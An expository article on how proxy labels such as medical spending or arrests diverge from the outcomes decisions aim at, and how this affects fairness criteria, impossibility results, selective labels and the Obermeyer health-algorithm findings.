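# Labels that differ from the outcome a decision should serve, and their effect on fairness criteria

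## What are a label, a target outcome and a fairness criterion?

Hospitals, courts and lenders use statistical models to help decide who gets extra care, who waits for trial in jail, and who gets a loan. Developers build such a model from past cases. Each case pairs what an organisation knew about a person at the time with something it recorded afterwards, such as a medical bill or an arrest. The model learns to predict this later record, called the *label*, for new people. Research on algorithmic fairness studies whether decisions based on these predictions treat groups equitably. Since about 2016, researchers have proposed many mathematical fairness criteria, most of which require some rate to be equal across groups, usually defined by race or sex.

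Most of these criteria compare decisions with labels, but the decision usually serves a purpose that the label only approximates. A hospital that predicts spending wants to find sick people, and a judge who reads a prediction of arrest wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime. If spending tracks sickness less closely in one group than in another, a model can predict spending accurately and satisfy a fairness criterion computed from spending, yet miss sick people in that group.

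### From a patient's need to a place in the programme

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use a risk-prediction algorithm to help choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital, and describes it in enough detail to follow a single decision from start to finish.

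The health system wants to enrol the patients who will benefit most from the programme. Benefit is the difference between how a patient would fare with the programme and without it, and nobody can observe both for the same patient. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest care needs will benefit most. Need is easier to think about than benefit, but records don't measure it directly either. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure.

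A model has to predict something definite, so someone has to define need as an outcome, such as whether a patient will be seriously ill over the coming year. This *target outcome* is what the decision is supposed to act on. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write $Y^*$ for the target outcome, which decision makers care about but the available data do not contain, and $Y$ for the observed quantity that the model predicts in its place.

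In the care programme, $Y$ is the patient's total medical expenditure in the coming year. It is appealing in large part because insurance claims already contain it. A label that stands in for a target outcome nobody recorded is a *proxy label*. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use older terms from the social sciences. Need is a *construct*, spending is its *operationalization*, and *construct validity* is how well an operationalization captures its construct. They trace the same chain from benefit to need to cost and find the last step weak, because two patients with the same needs but different access to care will probably have different costs.

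The algorithm calculates a *score*, $S$, its prediction of $Y$, from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year. These data include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The health system then applies two *thresholds* to the score. It automatically identifies patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and it refers those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considers whether the programme would help. The *decision*, $D$, equals 1 for a patient the system selects and 0 for everyone else.

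After the decision, selected patients get the nurses and the appointments, while the others continue with ordinary care. Neither $Y$ nor $Y^*$ directly measures how much this difference affects a patient's welfare.

Two separate problems can arise. The label may record the target outcome badly, as when spending understates the illness of people who struggle to see a doctor. Or the label may be accurate but the target outcome may be a poor guide to what people gain from selection, as would happen if the sickest patients were too ill for a care coordinator to help. Replacing spending with a better measure of illness would fix only the first problem.

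### How a wrong label passes its own test

Developers use $Y$ to train the model and to test it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, assume data on features, group membership and outcomes, and use such data both to construct a predictor and to check it for discrimination. This is sound practice if $Y$ is right, but if $Y$ is wrong, the test can't detect the error because it compares the model's predictions with the same wrong labels the model was trained on.

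Suppose two patients are equally ill. One lives near a clinic, goes often, and costs the insurer $12,000 in a year. The other has no car, cannot easily leave work, and costs the insurer $5,000. A good model of spending will predict about $5,000 for the second patient. The developer compares that prediction with the recorded $5,000 and finds almost no error, but the comparison does not take illness into account. More data or a better model would only bring the prediction closer to $5,000.

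Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the real algorithm. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same health care costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker.

Comparing one model with another may not reveal that a label differs from the target outcome. Jacobs and Wallach warn that risk scores which all use arrests as a proxy for crime will tend to agree, which gives a false sense of security. Comparing the model with human experts can also mislead. Guerdan and colleagues observe that research on human and machine judgement typically scores both against whatever labels are available, so if the label is cost, a doctor who judges illness instead could be scored as less accurate. Hardt and colleagues advise readers to choose reliable target variables and warn that the measurement of the target may itself be biased. But their criterion depends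 only on the prediction, the group and $Y$, so it cannot reveal an error in $Y$.

### Decisions against outcomes

Most fairness criteria are defined using a table that sorts a group's members by decision and outcome. To keep the table to four cells, let $Y$ be a yes-or-no label that is 1 if the patient's spending over the year is high and 0 otherwise.

| | $Y=1$ | $Y=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected ($D=1$)** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
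| **Not selected ($D=0$)** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

"Positive" does not mean "good" here. Selection for the care programme is a benefit, so the error that hurts a patient is a false negative. In a decision about pretrial detention, $Y=1$ might stand for a new arrest and $D=1$ for jail, so the error that hurts a defendant is a false positive.

Four rates summarise the table for a group:

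- The *base rate*, $p$, is the share of the whole group with $Y=1$.
- The *true positive rate*, TP/(TP+FN), is the share of positives whom the rule selects. The false negative rate (FNR) is whatever remains, 1 minus the true positive rate.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR), FP/(FP+TN), is the share of negatives whom the rule selects.
- The *positive predictive value* (PPV), TP/(TP+FP), is the share of selected people who are positive.

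A fairness criterion picks one or more such quantities and requires them to be the same in every group. Writing $A$ for the group a person belongs to, the standard ones are these:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | In symbols | Uses the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share of the group selected | $\Pr(D=1 \mid A)$ | No |
| Equal opportunity | true positive rate | $\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=1, A)$ | Yes |
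| False positive rate parity | false positive rate | $\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=0, A)$ | Yes |
| Equalized odds | true and false positive rates | $\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y, A)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | Yes |
| Predictive parity | positive predictive value | $\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, A)$ | Yes |
| Calibration across groups | share of positives at each score | $\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, A)$ for every $s$ | Yes |

Demographic parity is the only one of these criteria that an auditor can check without knowing anyone's outcome, so errors in the label can't affect the check. The label still shapes the score, though, and so affects which members of each group the rule selects. Hardt and colleagues object that a rule can satisfy demographic parity by selecting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that when base rates differ, demographic parity forbids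 even the perfect predictor, $D=Y$, which they think can hardly be considered discriminatory because it represents the actual outcome. This second objection depends on how well $Y$ measures the target outcome. If $Y$ is spending, and spending understates illness in one group, a rule that reproduces $Y$ exactly also reproduces the understatement.

The criteria that do use the outcome reflect different people's perspectives. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes equal error rates as fairness from the perspective of people who share an outcome. For example, a sick patient wants to know how likely the programme is to select sick patients like her. Predictive parity reflects the perspective of the decision maker, who knows whom the rule selected and wants to know how many of them were positive.

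Calibration closely resembles predictive parity, but a score can have one without the other. Suppose people who score 0.9 have a 90% chance of being positive, whatever their group, and people who score 0.6 have a 60% chance. If most people above the threshold score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the positive predictive values will differ even though each score corresponds to the same chance in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stronger version of calibration, in which a score of 0.3 must correspond to 30% positives in each group.

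Even so, calibration is a modest guarantee. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that a score that ranks everyone backwards can satisfy the weaker version. It also describes a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. If the groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

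An invented example shows how the criteria can disagree about one rule. Take two groups of 1,000 patients:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| $Y=1$, selected | 300 | 120 |
| $Y=1$, not selected | 200 | 80 |
| $Y=0$, selected | 100 | 40 |
| $Y=0$, not selected | 400 | 760 |

The rule selects 60% of the positives in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. In each group, 75% of the selected patients are positive, so it also satisfies predictive parity. But it violates demographic parity, because it selects 40% of group a and 16% of group b. It also selects 20% of the negatives in group a and 5% in group b, which violates false positive rate parity and therefore equalized odds.

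### Why a rule cannot meet all of them

The gap in false positive rates follows from the rest of the example. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that shows why, and a few lines of counting are enough to derive it. A group of $n$ people with base rate $p$ contains $pn$ positives, and the rule selects a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of them:

$$\text{TP} = (1-\text{FNR})\,pn$$

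Since PPV is TP/(TP+FP), the number of false positives must be

$$\text{FP} = \text{TP}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

Dividing by the number of negatives, $(1-p)n$, gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV and FNR are equal across two groups, the only term that can differ is $p/(1-p)$, the odds of being positive. When the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as the odds, unless both rates are zero. In the example, the odds are 1 in group a and 1/4 in group b, and the false positive rates are 20% and 5%.

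Chouldechova derived the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both sides' figures were correct. The recidivism rate in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the odds of recidivism were 1.04 and 0.64. If both groups had equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

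One can still equalize the false positive rates while keeping the predictive values equal, but Chouldechova calculates that the false negative rate for Black defendants would then have to rise to around 70%. The alternative is to let the predictive values differ, for instance by using a different threshold for each group, and Chouldechova thinks this may be better in at least some cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores, without a threshold. They consider the strong form of calibration and two balance conditions, which require the average score among positives to be the same in both groups, and likewise among negatives. The balance conditions correspond to equal error rates for yes-or-no decisions. All three conditions can hold at once only if the model can predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

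The core of the proof is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it. Let $u$ be the average score of negatives and $v$ the average score of positives, which the balance conditions make the same in both groups. Dividing the total score by the size of the group gives

$$(1-p)\,u + p\,v = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-v)$$

There is one such equation for each group. If the two values of $p$ differ, the only pair $(u, v)$ that satisfies both equations is $u=0$ and $v=1$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting all three conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

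Researchers disagree about what this means. Kleinberg and colleagues consider each condition a natural idea of fairness, so outside the two special cases, any set of scores can reasonably be criticized as biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the criteria themselves are flawed, so a conflict between them is weak evidence about the limits of fair decisions. They would rather weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each decision directly.

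### The base rates belong to the label

In both results, $p$ is the share of people with $Y=1$. This is the base rate of the label, which may differ from the base rate of the target outcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about where the positive and negative labels come from. They rightly count this as a strength, since the theorem then covers any data of the right form, including data with biased labels. But they don't consistently distinguish the label from the target outcome. They describe positive instances as people who "truly possess the property", yet in their court example the positive class consists of defendants who will be arrested again. Chouldechova is more explicit about the difference and calls it a key limitation of the COMPAS analysis. The outcome of interest is reoffending, but the data include only reoffending that came to light. In the FBI figures Chouldechova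 cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some defendants with $Y=0$ therefore probably did reoffend, and if the chance of getting caught differs between groups, the comparison of error rates may be misleading. The 51% and 39% are rates of recorded recidivism, and we can't tell from the data whether the gap between the true rates is narrower or wider.

Suppose that in the invented example the label is correct in group a, but 300 of the 760 unselected negatives in group b are seriously ill and had low bills only because they could not get to a doctor. The base rate of $Y^*$ is then 50% in both groups, so the impossibility results no longer rule out meeting every criterion on the target outcome. But the rule finds 60% of the sick patients in group a and only 24% (120 of 500) in group b, although it satisfied equal opportunity exactly on the label.

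The opposite error is also possible. If two groups have the same base rate of high spending but different rates of illness, a score that meets all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions on $Y$ cannot meet them all on $Y^*$ unless it predicts illness perfectly.

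## How do labels come to differ from the outcome that matters?

The 300 sick patients in the invented example had low bills because they could not get to a doctor. Labels can differ from the outcome that matters for other reasons too. An organisation may record an outcome less accurately for one group, record a related quantity instead, or treat somebody's past judgement as the outcome. The decision may determine whose outcomes are observed, or it may change the outcomes. Even an accurate label can leave out things that matter to the decision. These cases need separate treatment because the same prejudice can raise or lower a model's predictions, depending on how it enters the data.

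### Wrong values in the record

Suppose police officers search pedestrians and record whether each search turned up contraband. Rambachan and Roth (2020) point out in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that officers would bias this label if they fabricated evidence against Black pedestrians or ignored evidence against white ones. The label would still be meant to record the right outcome, but some of its values would be false. A model trained on it would predict contraband too often for Black pedestrians, too rarely for white ones, or both.

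An organisation can also record the wrong quantity accurately. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants personable sales staff, finds personability hard to measure, and uses sales figures instead. Even if the figures are accurate, they will understate how good the women are at the job if managers give the busiest shifts to men. Spending has the same defect when it is used as a label for medical need. Arrest has it too when used as a label for offending, and it also records offending unevenly.

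Other labels are people's opinions, such as a manager's performance review or an examiner's mark. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat such judgements as measurements and split the error in each one into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is error due to the item $j$, which may be ambiguous enough to mislead everybody. $\rho_i$ is the stable tendency of judge $i$, such as a lack of medical knowledge or a consistent preference for one answer. $\sigma_{ijt}$ varies with the occasion $t$, for example when the judge is tired. Asking the same person again can average out only $\sigma_{ijt}$. Asking more people helps with stable tendencies if those tendencies differ, but if most managers in a firm underrate the same group, the average of their reviews will underrate it too. Chew and colleagues found evidence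 of all three kinds of error in a dataset where people judged how pairs of sentences relate. This supports dividing error into these three parts, but it doesn't show how large the errors are when people judge other people.

### A causal diagram for labels

Guerdan and colleagues put the label and the decision into one causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The diagram has five variables:

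- $X$, the *covariates*, is the recorded information that the model can use, such as a medical history.
- $Z$, the *unobservables*, is information that the human decision maker may have but the model lacks, such as what a social worker heard on the phone.
- $D$ is the decision. It may combine a human judgement with an algorithm's prediction, but in data from before the algorithm's introduction it reflects human judgement alone.
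- $Y^*$ is the target outcome.
- $Y$ is the label.

The covariates affect both the human judgement and the algorithm's prediction, while the unobservables affect only the human judgement. The link from $Y^*$ to $Y$ is the *measurement model*, a set of assumptions about how the label relates to the target outcome. Every predictive system has one, even if nobody wrote it down. A developer who uses $Y$ without adjustment assumes that $Y = Y^*$. Guerdan and colleagues found this assumption in five published methods for combining human and machine decisions.

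The other important arrow runs from $D$ to $Y$ and $Y^*$. Some tasks don't have this arrow. For example, guessing the number of calories in a meal does not change the meal. Guerdan and colleagues call such tasks *decision-independent*. Of the five sources of bias they identify, only *outcome measurement error*, which covers all the wrong values described so far, can affect these tasks.

Most consequential decisions are *decision-dependent*, and the remaining four sources also apply to them. *Intervention effects* arise when past decisions changed the outcomes in the data. For example, a school might want to tutor the students who would fail without help. In one group of past students, 60% would have failed without tutoring, but the school tutored them all and only 20% failed. A model trained on these records predicts a 20% risk for similar students and ranks them as lower risk than students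 who had no tutor and failed 30% of the time. If the school follows the model, it will withdraw tutoring from the students who most need it. The label correctly records who failed, but the target outcome is whether a student would have failed without tutoring, which the school never saw for the students it tutored.

When the decision offers an opportunity, such as a loan or release on bail, the target outcome is instead what would happen if the person received it. This leads to *selective labels*. For example, a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The missing labels would matter less if the bank had approved people at random, but it chooses its borrowers, so they differ from applicants in general. Guerdan and colleagues call this *selection bias*. This bias is harder to correct if there is also *confounding*, meaning that something in $Z$ affected both the decision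 and the outcome. For instance, a loan officer may reject applicants who seem unreliable in person, and those applicants may also be less likely to repay. The developer can adjust for differences in $X$ but has no record of the officer's impression.

One dataset can have several of these problems. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) consider a university that wants to admit students by their intellectual potential. It uses later grades as the label, although discrimination may lead to different grades for students with equal potential, and it has grades only for the students it admitted. Collecting grades for everyone would supply the missing labels but would not correct any effect of discrimination on the grades.

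### How prejudiced selection can reverse itself

Many people expect a model trained on biased decisions to repeat the bias. Rambachan and Roth show that selective labels can do the opposite. In their main example, a police officer considers a pedestrian's recorded characteristics $X$ and also things the data will not contain, $Z$, such as the pedestrian's behaviour. The officer searches the pedestrian if

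$$\mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid X, Z, A] \ge c - \tau A$$

The left side is the chance that the pedestrian carries contraband, $c$ is the cost of a search, and $A$ is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. $\tau$ measures prejudice. The larger it is, the less suspicion the officer needs before searching a Black pedestrian. Each search produces a correct label, and the developer trains the model only on people officers searched.

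Suppose 100 Black pedestrians look identical in the data, but officers can see that 20 of them behave very suspiciously and another 30 slightly suspiciously. Half of the first group carry contraband, as do 20% of the second group and 4% of the remaining 50 people. The last three columns show what a model would predict for all 100 people under three choices of label.

| Officer searches if the chance is at least | People searched | Contraband found | Label: contraband, searched people only | Label: whether the officer searched | Label: contraband, counting unsearched people as 0 |
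|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 50 | 16 | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| 0% | 100 | 18 | 18% | 100% | 18% |

The officer with the 30% threshold searches only the most suspicious people, so the model learns an exaggerated risk of 50%. A more prejudiced officer searches more people and finds contraband in a smaller share of searches. If the officer searches everybody, the sample is representative and the model learns the true rate of 18%. So in this column, more prejudice leads to lower predictions. Predictions for white pedestrians stay the same, because $\tau$ doesn't affect which of them the officer searches.

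The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let $\mu$ be the true rate among people with given values of $X$ and $A$, and let $V$ be the amount by which the officer's extra information raises or lowers the estimate for one person. The officer searches when $V \ge c - \tau A - \mu$, so the model's prediction is

$$\mu + \mathbb{E}[V \mid V \ge c - \tau A - \mu]$$

As $\tau$ grows, the cut-off for Black pedestrians falls, and the average of $V$ above it falls or stays the same. An automated rule with a fixed threshold will therefore search as many Black pedestrians or, typically, fewer if its training data came from more prejudiced officers. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. It also occurs in hiring, where prejudice leads to fewer labels for the disadvantaged group. A prejudiced manager hires only Black applicants who are exceptional in ways the data don't record, so the model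 overestimates how productive other Black applicants would be.

Bias reversal compares more and less prejudiced decision makers, so it doesn't imply that the resulting rule is fair. It also depends on the label. The last two columns of the table rise with prejudice, as the phrase "bias in, bias out" would suggest. A model trained to predict the search itself copies the officers' decisions. If the developer instead counts everyone unsearched as carrying nothing, searching more Black pedestrians gives more of them positive labels. Rambachan and Roth note that both practices occur, the first in software that automates hiring and the second in some medical applications.

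The result needs four assumptions:

- The developer sees outcomes only for selected people and trains only on them.
- Prejudice works by shifting the decision maker's threshold for one group.
- The decision maker uses relevant information that the data lack.
- The recorded outcome is correct for everyone selected.

Label bias violates the assumption of a correct record, even if the other three still hold. Write the label as $Y = Y^* + e$, where $e$ is the recording error. The prediction becomes

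$$\mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid X, A, D=1] + \mathbb{E}[e \mid X, A, D=1]$$

and the theorem covers only the first term. The second can rise with prejudice and outweigh it. Suppose that the officer with the 10% threshold also plants evidence on 10 of the 34 innocent people searched. The records then show contraband in 26 of 50 searches, or 52%, which is higher than the 50% from the less prejudiced officer. Predicting searches, or counting unsearched people as zeros, also puts the officer's prejudice into the label. In addition, those two methods drop the assumption that the developer trains only on selected people.

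Rambachan and Roth illustrate the theory with records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only the stops with searches, hid the officers' stated reasons for the stop from the final model, and deleted searches to imitate officers with different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice increased, the model placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half when it predicted contraband among searched people, but more when it predicted either alternative label. The simulated officers were built to follow the theory, so the exercise can't show whether real officers' prejudice worked this way. The direction of the effect can also change if the model can't use race or infer it from other features.

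### Fairness checks on selected people

Selective labels can also make a fairness check meaningless. Suppose a bank approves 90 of the 100 creditworthy applicants in one group and 50 of the 100 in another. The true positive rates are 90% and 50%. But the bank sees repayment only for the people it approved, so the true positive rate in that sample is 100% for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that a test of equal opportunity on accepted people therefore always finds zero disparity. They also prove that equal accuracy among accepted people does not guarantee equal accuracy overall.

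The bank could predict the missing labels and include them in the check, but this introduces another error. Let $r_a$ be the share of group $a$ that the bank rejects, and let $\varepsilon_a$ be the average amount by which the predicted labels exceed the true ones among those rejected. For two groups, 1 and 0, the measured gap in accuracy is

$$\text{true gap} - (r_1\varepsilon_1 - r_0\varepsilon_0)$$

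Overestimating how many rejected applicants would have repaid makes correct rejections look like mistakes, and the effect is largest in a group that the bank often rejects. An algorithm that minimises the measured gap between groups may do so by exploiting these estimation errors.

Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm accepts some uncertain applicants and learns from the results. They tested it in a simulated lending market where credit scores rise after repayment and fall after default. Four existing algorithms left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 in true positive rates, compared with 0.03 for the new one and 0.05 for an algorithm that could see every true label. However, the new algorithm's reward was lower, at about 1,250 compared with about 1,630 for the existing ones. It did less well in simulated school admissions, where no algorithm got the gap in pass rates below the target of 0.05. The theory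 also requires that anyone the system might reject had some chance of acceptance earlier, and that observed labels are correct, so it does not deal with biased grades like those in Rateike and colleagues' example.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what an analyst can learn about the fairness-accuracy frontier from incomplete outcomes, without changing who gets selected. The frontier is the set of best combinations of fairness and accuracy that any algorithm could achieve. The framework allows fairness and accuracy to be measured differently. For example, if fairness is measured by demographic parity, missing outcomes create uncertainty only about accuracy.

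### Payoffs that the label leaves out

The causal diagram allows only one target outcome, but decision makers often care about several. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, call the resulting problem *omitted-payoff bias*. They studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges were legally supposed to consider the risk that a defendant would not return to court. In simulations, using an algorithm that predicted this risk could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

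Comparing judges with an algorithm on court appearances alone would be unfair to judges who also had other aims. For example, a judge might see two defendants, one with a 20% risk of missing court and one with a 25% risk. The second is the only carer for two children, so the judge releases the second and jails the first. Measured only by court appearances, this looks like a mistake, and an algorithm that did the reverse would look better. Even if the label records every court appearance correctly, the comparison leaves out the children's care, which the judge was right to consider.

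Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues checked some of the other payoffs. Their simulated rule also reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and could do so while reducing racial disparities in jailing. This makes it less likely that the algorithm's advantage came from ignoring those aims, but researchers can't run the same check on payoffs that the data don't contain.

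A label can also omit payoffs because they fall on others and not on the organisation. Passi and Barocas discuss US colleges that predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. A college can split a $20,000 scholarship for one needy student into four smaller awards for wealthier students, who pay the rest of their tuition. The predictions may be accurate and the college may earn more, but the label omits the loss to the needy student.

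### Why teams choose the labels they do

Passi and Barocas based their account on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One project was for a company they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people who had poor credit and wanted to finance a car. A manager wanted to improve the quality of these leads. The business team decided that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance, which made dealers' past approvals the natural label, but few dealers shared them. The team used credit scores instead, and then switched to whether a score was above 500, because market research suggested that approval became much more likely above that point.

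Passi and Barocas call this a "chain of proxies". Each step made sense given the data, but the steps changed who could benefit. A model of dealers' approvals would give most people a chance with some dealer, though it might also reproduce the dealers' prejudices. A cut-off at a credit score of 500 would exclude people below it even if dealers had financed similar customers before. The team did not explicitly debate these ethical differences. It stopped the project because CarCorp had only approximate score ranges, for about 10% of its leads, and the models did barely better than chance for people scoring between 476 and 525.

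For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about past projects and a hypothetical one. *Bricolage* is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand. The participants weighed five criteria when they constructed a label: validity (how well it captured the concept), predictive performance, simplicity, portability to other institutions, and the resources it required.

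Participants were often more flexible about label validity than about predictive performance. One participant used a firm AUC cut-off of 0.7 to decide whether a project should continue. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. No single number can show whether a label is valid, so participants relied on judgement and accepted more imperfection when they thought the stakes were low.

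Another participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with a cardiovascular outcome, but switched to kidney function because the first outcome was hard to predict. Kidney function was closely related to the biomarkers already in the data, so the inputs were very close to the definition of the outcome and good predictions might mean little. The participant accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model for clinical use.

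Labels can also differ from the outcome that matters because data on that outcome are scarce. A data scientist at an online maths platform wanted to know whether new content helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools and did not want to take up class time with more tests. The team used pupils' performance in an early lesson as a substitute and checked it against the available scores. This check provided some evidence that the label measured the right thing, which the kidney outcome lacked.

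The participants came from the researchers' professional networks and described their own projects, so the interviews can't show how common each compromise is. But they suggest that a poor label can stay in use because its flaws are harder to see than a low accuracy score. One participant built a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests with good accuracy, then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. The clinic wanted to use the model on all its patients. The team found no feasible workaround and abandoned the project.

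## How much has the choice of label changed who is selected in practice?

The simplest way to test whether a label matters is to train two models on the same people, with the same inputs and method but different labels. If both models select nearly the same people, the choice of label has little practical importance. Researchers have made this comparison with real records from health care and tax enforcement, and a study of knee X-rays made a similar one. In all three, the choice of label greatly changed who would get the extra care, the audit or the chance of surgery.

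### Equal costs, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured and in primary care at the hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had each patient's score, and the patient's costs and illnesses in the year the score was meant to predict. This let them check calibration (whether people with the same score have the same average outcome) against both cost and health.

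The scores were close to calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But the scores were far from calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, where the health system automatically identifies patients for the care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

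Simple averages would not have revealed the problem. Black patients in the sample cost more per year than white patients, $8,442 compared with $7,540, and their average score was slightly higher. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

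Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible causes. Poorer patients may struggle with transport, childcare or time off work even when they have insurance. Some Black patients distrust the health care system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor. The hospital's data can't show how much each cause contributes, but any of them would lower a patient's spending without making the patient healthier.

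The researchers simulated a series of swaps to estimate how many places were affected. They compared a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swaps raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

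The 46.5% came from swapping patients based on the number of conditions they turned out to have, not from an algorithm, which would have to predict that number. It measures how far the selection was from one that treats equally sick patients alike. Finding out what a new label could achieve requires training a model on it.

### Three labels for one programme

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs, which again excluded race. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

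| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the selected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If the programme had 300 places, about 42 would go to Black patients under the first model, 63 under the second and 80 under the third.

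Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' performance as notably similar. That description fits avoidable costs, where the model trained on chronic conditions does almost as well as the one trained on total cost, but it fits the other two outcomes less well. When the label changes from total cost to chronic conditions, the selected group accounts for about a quarter less of total spending and about 40% more of the chronic illness. Still, the Black share of the group changes by more than any of the performance figures, and a developer who looked only at performance could easily regard the three labels as interchangeable.

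Models can make similar predictions overall and still select different people because the programme takes so few patients. Most patients are healthy and cost little, and any of the models will give them low scores. The models' disagreements matter only among the sick, where a moderate difference in score can move a patient across the threshold.

None of the three labels is obviously a mistake. Predicting cost has some logic because the programme exists partly to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system that cared only about savings would therefore have a reason to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost, and doing so would raise the Black share of the selected group by half.

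### What doctors and the developer corrected

Doctors make the final decision about the patients the algorithm refers to them, and they can see things the score misses. But they changed the racial make-up of the programme very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83).

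Doctors could have raised the Black share of enrolled patients further. If they had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the original score, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black. If they had ignored the original score and enrolled the patients with the most predicted conditions overall, the share would have been 29.2%. Those patients would also have accounted for 7.6% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.3% for the patients who actually enrolled. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, so we can't attribute all of this difference to doctors' judgement.

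Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in this larger dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

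This is good evidence that the label caused most of the measured disparity, since only the label changed, but weaker evidence that the new scores rank patients correctly. The new label was partly a measure of health, and the test counted chronic conditions, so the model may have done well in part because the test resembled the label it was trained on. The 84% figure also comes from an experiment, and the researchers and the manufacturer hoped to include the improvements in a later round of development.

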